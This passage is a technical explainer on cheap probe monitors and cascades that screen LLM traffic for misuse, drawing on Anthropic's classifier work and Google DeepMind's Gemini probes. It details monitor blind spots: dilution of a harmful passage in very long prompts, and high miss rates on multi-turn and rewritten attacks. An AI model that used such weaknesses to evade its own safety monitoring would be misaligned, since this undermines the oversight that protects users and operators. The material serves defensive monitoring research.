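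On examples like those in training, the retrained layer had a much higher error than dedicated classifiers that matched it on the test prompts. The researchers suggest that it generalised better because it was built on a larger model. Comparing monitors only on examples like the training data would again have been misleading, because it would have underrated the retrained layer.

### The cost of a cascade

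Cunningham and colleagues then used each cheap monitor as the first stage of a cascade. Prompts that scored below a threshold counted as harmless, and the rest went to a classifier as large as the main model. The cost per prompt is

total = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. Harmful prompts are so rare in real traffic that their cost hardly matters.

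Suppose an operator limits screening to 5% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. A moving-average probe uses 0.1%, which leaves enough to escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts. The suffix probe leaves enough for 2%, and the retrained layer for only 0.75%. This is why the moving-average probe was the best first stage at limits below 5%, although the retrained layer was more accurate by itself. At higher limits, the retrained layer generally did better.

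Both reduced compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The moving-average probe achieves a tenfold reduction when it escalates 9.9% of harmless prompts. A dedicated classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model could reduce compute at most fourfold as a first stage, even if it escalated no prompts.

The cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, which can happen when the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Suppose the large classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. If the probe dismisses 20 of those 50 but only one of the 90, the cascade catches 89 and wrongly flags 30. The researchers did not test whether people who knew about the probes could find prompts that reliably got past them.

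### When the first stage is most of the bill

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system built for Anthropic's live traffic. They first replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and answers with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing, because an answer that looks harmless on its own may be plainly harmful when read with the question. This improved detection but required 50% more computation than the earlier system.

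To reduce the cost, they put a smaller language model in front of an updated exchange classifier. The smaller model cost about a third as much and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77% of it. A stricter threshold would save little, since the cost would be 0.333 even if the first stage escalated nothing. If the first stage were almost free, escalating the same 10% would cost only 0.1, and halving the escalations would halve the cost.

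A probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that even a probe on every layer needs several hundred thousand operations per token, compared with billions for a small language model.

### Training on conversations that become harmful later

The new probe has to score a conversation while the model is still answering, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one continues as homework and the other turns into a request for a weapon. Ordinary training labels the opening harmless in the first and harmful in the second, so the best-fitting probability of harm for the opening is 0.5. A probe trained this way would give elevated harm scores to many innocent conversations.

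Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They first smoothed the scores by averaging each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z_t = (1/16) × Σ_k (w·h_(t−k) + b), for k from 0 to 15

Here h joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. Scoring over a window of tokens limits the effect of an isolated high score, while a run of high scores still stands out. In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

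The second change was to weight the training loss, the penalty that the fitting procedure tries to minimise:

loss = Σ_t α_t × ℓ(y, z_t), with α_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The label y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. The term ℓ is the usual logistic regression loss, which is −log σ(z) for a harmful conversation and −log(1 − σ(z)) for a harmless one. The weights α_t are concentrated on the positions with the highest scores.

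Suppose the smoothed scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 4. The last position then receives more than 99.9% of the weight.

| Label of the conversation | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.35 | 4.02 |

If the conversation is harmful, the probe's low score for the opening and high score for the end are both correct. Equal weights penalise the probe heavily for the opening score, but the new weights barely do. If the conversation is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm. The new weights penalise it in full instead of averaging it with two correct scores, which makes sense when a single alarm can stop the answer.

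Because the weights always add up to 1, a harmful conversation that scores −4 throughout still has a loss of 4.02. The probe can reduce this loss only by raising its score somewhere in the conversation.

McKenzie and colleagues used a softmax-weighted average of token scores to give a finished conversation a single score. Anthropic instead applies the weights to the training penalty at each position, and its probe gives a new score after every token.

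### What each part contributed

To test these choices, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about weapons. None came from people whose exchanges were in the training data. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the collection of real user conversations, and measured how often it failed to flag a harmful answer.

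The probe did worst without smoothing or weighting, better with either one, and best with both. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. The weighted loss worked better than a method that used the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole conversation. With that method, the probe learns only from the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult.

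Using every layer gave a failure rate of about 1.4%, and using fewer layers was consistently worse. The failure rate is not quite the probe's miss rate, since some attempts may have produced nothing harmful to catch. Training on more than about a quarter of the available data did not help.

The finished probe did better than the small language model from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the second-stage classifier, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. These are hard cases for a weapons monitor because they share vocabulary and subject matter with harmful requests. The threshold based on WildChat would not show this problem clearly, since few WildChat conversations are likely to concern advanced chemistry or biology.

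Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and much better than combining the two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less strongly with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller language model's scores did. A second monitor helps most when its errors differ from the first's, as the Gaussian formula in the previous section showed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which favours the combinations somewhat, but equal weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier did almost as well.

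### A month of live traffic

The final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every conversation as the model answers.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the conversation to the Haiku classifier.
3. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.
4. The system blocks the conversation if the final score is too high.

Anthropic ran the two-stage system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the escalated conversations.

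The new system used about 8 times less compute than the cascade without probes. The formula gives a ratio of 7.9 (0.433/0.055) if the probe's own compute is counted as zero. Replacing the first stage with such a probe would have cut compute by a factor of 4.3 at the old escalation rate of 10%, and lowering that rate to 5.5% accounts for the rest.

The new system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the original exchange classifier on all traffic. Part of this reduction came from the updated second-stage classifier, which used about a third of the original's compute. On these figures, screening reduced compute by a further factor of roughly 13. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

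Anthropic also contrasts the final system's 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for the first version. But Cunningham and colleagues list lower rates for the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade without probes (0.036%). These figures come from different models and periods, so small differences may mean little. Still, they suggest that the probe mainly reduced compute, and that most of the drop in refusals came before it was added.

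Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the final system. They found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

### Ninety true alarms and fifty thousand false ones

A probe can be accurate enough to decide which conversations need a second check and still be far too inaccurate to decide which ones to block. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful, and the probe has 90% recall at a 5% FPR. It flags 90 harmful conversations and

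0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

harmless ones. Only one alarm in about 556 is correct.

If the service refused every conversation that the probe flagged, it would turn away 5% of harmless conversations, 100 times the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's test. This would make the service unusable for many customers. If the service instead sends flagged conversations to the second stage, most users notice at most a short delay, and that stage needs about 5% of the compute it would need to screen all traffic.

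Now suppose the second stage catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The service would block 81 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones. Most of the blocked conversations would still be harmless, but only about one harmless conversation in 2,000 would be blocked.

The second stage never receives the ten harmful conversations that the probe missed, so even a perfect classifier there could not raise the system's recall above 90%. The only way to catch more of them within this design is to lower the probe's threshold. In the Gaussian model, doing so quickly increases the number of conversations that the second stage must process.

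| Harmful conversations escalated | Harmful conversations lost | Harmless conversations escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 95 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 99 | 1 | 274,000 |

Catching the first five of the ten doubles the second stage's work, and catching four more nearly triples it from there. Because a probe uses little compute, the operator can use the compute saved in the first stage to escalate more conversations.

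The table's figures are also optimistic because they are based on the assumption that scores for harmful conversations follow a bell curve. Mildly worded harmful requests may score far lower than that curve predicts. Escalating only high-scoring conversations corrects confident false alarms, which escalating only uncertain ones does not. Neither method catches harmful conversations that the first stage confidently scores as harmless.

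An operator can look for such misses by sending a small random sample of low-scoring conversations to the second stage, but when harm is this rare, the sample will probably contain none. In the example, about 950,000 conversations score below the threshold and ten of them are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. Writing test cases is therefore a more practical way to find the probe's weaknesses, though it reveals only those that someone thought to test.

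### Using a probe after escalation

A probe's score can still be useful in the second stage, and Anthropic's system gives it slightly more weight than the classifier's score in the final decision. In the Gaussian model from the rare-event example, the threshold for a 5% FPR lies 1.64 standard deviations above the average harmless score. A score 3 standard deviations above that average is about 50 times as strong evidence of harm as a score that barely passes the threshold. The second stage would lose this information if it received only the decision to escalate.

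Probes could also give an LLM monitor more detailed information, such as a deception score for every sentence. This takes little extra computation because the main model has already computed the hidden states. The scores could help most when the transcript alone is not enough, such as when an honest and a dishonest model both reply "I do not know the answer".

A first-stage probe needs high recall at whatever false positive rate the operator can handle. A second-stage probe should instead be tested on how much it improves the LLM monitor's decisions.

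The LLM monitor could count the same evidence twice. Suppose the first-stage probe escalates a harmless essay on the history of chemical weapons because of its vocabulary. A second probe trained on similar data will probably give the essay a high score for the same reason. If the LLM monitor treats that score as independent confirmation, it may flag an essay it would otherwise have passed. Training the monitor with the probe scores included could teach it how much weight to give them. Another option is to report only which sentences score higher than the rest of the conversation, which leaves out the overall level that caused the escalation.

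### The same design for cybersecurity

Anthropic now uses a similar cascade to screen requests about hacking. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to an LLM classifier. The decision to block depends on both. The training data gives extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these could enable large-scale abuse.

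Defenders and attackers both look for weaknesses in software, so whether a cybersecurity request is harmful often depends on who is asking. Anthropic settles some of these cases by rule. Claude Opus 5 may search for vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. The classifiers for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, blocked both. Flagging a source code search could therefore be correct for Fable 5 and a false alarm for Opus 5, even if the probe gave the request the same score on both models.

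In September, Anthropic said the probe for Claude Fable 5.1 escalates traffic it flags as "cyber related". Taken literally, this is an easier task than detecting harm, because people can usually agree on whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and vocabulary is a fairly good guide to the topic. The harder question of whether the request is acceptable is then left mainly to the second stage. However, a service used by many programmers would have to escalate more harmless traffic.

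Anthropic has also made some false alarms less disruptive for users. On most interfaces, when the system flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Customers who do defensive security work can apply for exemptions from some blocks on certain models.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

A newer monitor at Anthropic uses the main model's own assessment instead of a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns and how urgently a person should review it. The system reuses the stored computations for the conversation, so it only needs extra computation for the instruction and a brief answer. The suffix probe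 also reuses stored computations, but it reads the hidden state without generating any text.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. At that false positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags, so a priority score is useful to human reviewers.

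Zhang and colleagues report that since self-assessment began running in June, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment does not block anything itself. It runs after the response, so Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards to stop harmful answers.

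## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, but some inputs are far longer than in the cases so far. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a hundred of them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most probes trained on short prompts either missed harmful requests in long ones or raised too many false alarms, so the researchers designed new probes.

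Attackers and defenders ask similar questions, so the researchers included "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. Examples include questions about a past data breach and requests to check code for weaknesses.

### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

The researchers list 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 conversations that become malicious over several turns. The test data differed from these in several ways:

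- The ordinary harmless prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding.
- The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the training attacks had fewer than 10,000.
- Some attacks were known jailbreaks, and others were short attacks that a language model had rewritten.

The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. A harmful request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Because the request stays intact, these prompts mainly test whether a monitor can find it, not whether it can detect an attack whose purpose becomes clear only from many separate passages.

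The researchers excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they reused requests from the short training data. The published error rates are consistent with a final test set of 231 long attacks, 259 multi-turn attacks and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations. With sets this small, differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence.

For each probe, Google DeepMind chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. The miss rate on attacks had a weight of 5, and the false positive rates on hard negatives and ordinary prompts had weights of 2 and 50. The validation data for this step contained only short prompts, but the thresholds then had to work on prompts hundreds of times longer.

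### A hundred harmful tokens among 100,000

In the earlier example of averaging, harmful tokens scored 4 and all others −4. With the same scores, a prompt of 100,000 tokens that contains a harmful 100-token passage has a mean of

(100 × 4 + 99,900 × (−4))/100,000 = −3.992

A harmless prompt would average −4, so the passage raises the mean by only 0.008. The mean also varies between prompts for harmless reasons, such as their subject. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 at every length, the Gaussian model predicts the following AUROCs.

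| Length of prompt in tokens | Rise in the mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.51 |

The same harmful passage is easy to detect in the shortest prompt but almost impossible to detect in the longest, even though the hidden states for that passage may indicate harm just as clearly in both.

Taking the maximum token score avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose harmless token scores are independent and follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless 100-token texts must be 3.7 standard deviations above the average token score, and each token has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. A harmless text of 100,000 tokens would have about ten tokens above that threshold on average, and a more than 99.99% chance of being flagged.

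Raising the threshold to 5.2 standard deviations would bring the false positive rate on the long texts back to 1%. Taking the maximum token score can therefore work on long inputs if harmful tokens score high enough, but the operator has to set the threshold using long texts. Real token scores are not independent, so false alarms increase less than in this calculation.

### How each probe combines the tokens

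The linear probe with mean pooling computes

score = (1/n) Σ_t w·h_t

where n is the number of tokens. The researchers also tested Anthropic's moving-average probe.

Their other probes first pass each hidden state through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. Its output, y_t, goes to several "heads", each of which can learn a different pattern. For an attention probe with H heads, the score is

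score = Σ_k [Σ_t exp(q_k·y_t)(v_k·y_t) / Σ_t exp(q_k·y_t)], for k from 1 to H

Each head weights the tokens in the same way as the single-head attention probe described earlier. A head can give extra weight to the tokens in a short passage, but the weights must add up to 1 over the whole text, so the passage's share shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose each token in a 100-token passage gets 55 times the weight of a token outside it. The passage receives 86% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 5% in a 100,000-token prompt. An attention probe that works well on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones.

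The researchers' MultiMax probe replaces this average with a maximum for each head:

score = Σ_k max_t (v_k·y_t)

Extra harmless text can raise this score but cannot lower it. *Speculative Probing* (2026), a study of cheaper LLM monitors, later used MultiMax as a baseline to represent probes in production.

Their rolling attention probe is a compromise between an average and a maximum. For each window of ten tokens, it computes an attention-weighted average:

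a_t = Σ_j α_j(v·y_j) / Σ_j α_j, for j from t − 9 to t

Here α_j is the attention weight of token j. Each head outputs the highest a_t in the text. A harmful passage of at least ten tokens can fill a window, so text elsewhere cannot dilute it. A single stray token also has less influence than in MultiMax, unless its attention weight is much larger than the others in the window. With equal weights and independent noise, averaging ten tokens reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

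AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the best ones, also searched for probe designs. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final design adjusts values with learned gates before pooling, and uses the highest and lowest values across the text.

### Where the linear probe falls behind

The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is the false positive rate on long harmless prompts, and the other columns are miss rates.

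| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks | Long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 7.8 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
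| AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The plain linear probe missed nearly every long attack, while the rolling attention probe missed 3%. The plain probe was also 37 percentage points worse on multi-turn attacks and 68 points worse on known jailbreaks. The gap was only about five points on short attacks and on rewritten ones.

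On long inputs, pooling is a bigger problem than the linear boundary. The moving-average probe is also linear and differs only in its pooling, yet it missed just 1.7% of long attacks. However, it raised many false alarms, including on 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The attention probe includes a neural network but still missed 88% of long attacks. It raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' own statement that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

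MultiMax uses a pure maximum, which can cause false alarms. It flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads, which adds up 20 separate maxima, flagged 82%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* requires several windows to support a prediction, to limit such false alarms. Its training method also penalises uneven scores across the selected windows in harmless conversations, where a single keyword might otherwise cause an alarm.

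The comparison may exaggerate how badly linear probes do on short inputs. On academic datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression had reached 0.95. The researchers attribute their lower score to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Better settings might narrow the gap on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, but they would be unlikely to overcome the dilution in a 900,000-token prompt.

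On those academic datasets, the ordinary attention probe did best, with a median AUROC of 0.98, and the designs for long inputs gave no advantage. How much those designs help depends on the difference in input length between training and use. Hallucination detection shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), max pooling's lead over mean pooling on one model grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points as the maximum answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The prompts and label balance also changed, so length may not explain the whole increase.

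Another solution is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory. The rolling attention probe was nearly as accurate without this expense.

LLM monitors can also miss a short passage in a long prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks. *LongGuard* (2026) found that language models that classify text as safe or unsafe gave less attention to an unsafe passage as the amount of harmless text around it grew. When the researchers repeated the passage so that harmless text no longer diluted it, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not cause the drop in attention.

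### Choosing among a hundred random starts

A neural network probe starts from random weights, and different starting points can produce probes that do equally well in training but behave differently on new data. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The table shows weighted test errors in percent for the median seed, the chosen seed and the seed that did best on the test data.

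| Design | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| MultiMax | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Linear, mean | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |

Choosing a seed using validation data reduced test error by 0.8 points on average, though the median reduction was 0.3. For the moving-average probe, it slightly increased the error. The choice of probe design mattered more, since the median-seed errors of the linear mean probe and the rolling attention probe differed by 3.7 points.

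The last column shows why researchers should not choose a seed using the test data. The attention probe's error would fall from 3.5% to 1.8%, making it look better than Gemini Flash at 2.0%. Some of that improvement would be luck, since the best of 100 seeds on one test set would probably do worse on fresh data. Some may be real, but short validation prompts cannot show which seeds handle long inputs well. Adding long prompts to the validation data could help in choosing both the seed and the threshold, and would avoid most of the computation needed to train on them.

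The researchers avoided this mistake when choosing seeds, but test data influenced other choices. They compared all the designs on the test sets before selecting the rolling attention probe for further experiments, so that probe's results may be slightly optimistic. AlphaEvolve's search also used errors on long prompts as feedback, so long prompts influenced the design of its final probe even though the probe was trained only on short ones.

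The paper's separate error rates are a better basis for comparison than its overall errors, which don't match its text or its stated weights. The paper states that one version of the rolling attention probe outperformed every language model, but its results table gives that version an overall error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applying the stated weights to the nine published error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash, rather than the reported 2.0%, and about 12.3% for the linear mean probe, rather than the reported 6.2%.

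Whether a probe beats a language model can also depend on how the error is weighted. In an earlier version of the analysis, the miss rate had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the rolling attention probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The researchers could adjust the probe's threshold to suit the weights, but the prompted models gave only a yes or no answer.

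### Consulting Gemini Flash in the uncertain band

The researchers combined the rolling attention probe with a prompted language model in a two-threshold cascade. Prompts that score below the lower threshold are classified as harmless, and those above the upper threshold as harmful. The language model classifies only the prompts in between, and its answer replaces the probe's. Like McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, this one can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score is uncertain.

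A simple way to set the thresholds is to place them at equal distances on either side of the probe's normal threshold. Kramár and colleagues also used a more flexible method that starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then works inwards from both ends of the probe's ranking. If the probe takes over the k lowest-scoring prompts and classifies them as harmless, the total error changes by

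L(k) = Σ_i (loss if the probe calls prompt i harmless − loss of the language model on prompt i)

where i runs from 1 to k. A matching sum, R(k), covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe classifies as harmful. Because the two ends do not affect each other, the method can find the best saving at each end separately and combine them.

Suppose six prompts are ranked from lowest to highest probe score, and prompts 3, 5 and 6 are harmful. The language model wrongly flags prompt 2 and gets the rest right. Having the probe classify prompt 1 instead changes nothing, adding prompt 2 removes an error, and adding prompt 3 introduces one, so the lower threshold belongs between prompts 2 and 3. The same process, starting from prompt 6 and working down, puts the upper threshold between prompts 4 and 5. The cascade sends only prompts 3 and 4 to the language model and makes no errors. The language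 model alone makes one error, as does the probe alone at its best threshold.

False alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as misses, so the band need not be symmetrical. It may be worth checking more high-scoring prompts than low-scoring ones.

The cascade with Gemini Flash had a lower test error than either Flash or the probe alone, and cost roughly one fiftieth as much to run as Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on some prompts with extreme scores. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of cost.

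The paper gives both 8% and 3% as the share of prompts the best cascade sent to Flash, so the actual share is unclear. If every prompt cost the same to check, one fiftieth of the cost would mean sending about 2%. Prompt length could explain the difference, since a short prompt costs far less to check than one with a million tokens.

The cascades' lower cost is more certain than their improvement in accuracy, because the confidence intervals overlap for most of the cascades and single monitors. The researchers report setting the thresholds on validation data, but also report varying them and plotting the results directly on the test data. They consider this use of the test data harmless because they varied only one quantity, but it may make the best cascade look slightly better than it is.

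### Deployment and remaining errors

Google DeepMind drew on these findings when it deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Unlike Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues do not report how much live traffic the probes flag or send to a second stage. Their long prompts are also synthetic, so error rates on real traffic could differ.

The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of rewritten attacks, while Flash missed 21% of the rewritten ones. The researchers suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors. They conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. They tested only probes that read the user's input at a single layer, so they did not study whether a probe could stop a harmful answer partway through.

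Replacing the language model creates another problem, because a probe's weights apply only to the hidden states of the model it was trained on. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, propose reusing a probe by describing each text with the angles between its hidden states and those of several hundred fixed reference texts. Any model can process the same reference texts, so the angles are comparable even between models whose hidden states differ in size.

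On average, probes transferred to another model this way kept at least 85% of their AUROC advantage over guessing, without labelled examples from the new model. On a dataset of unsafe conversations, AUROC fell from 0.95 on the original model to 0.86 after transfer, even when the researchers used other models to choose the most reliable probe. In the Gaussian model, that drop would reduce recall at a 1% false positive rate from about 50% to 21%, so an operator would still need to test a transferred probe before relying on it.
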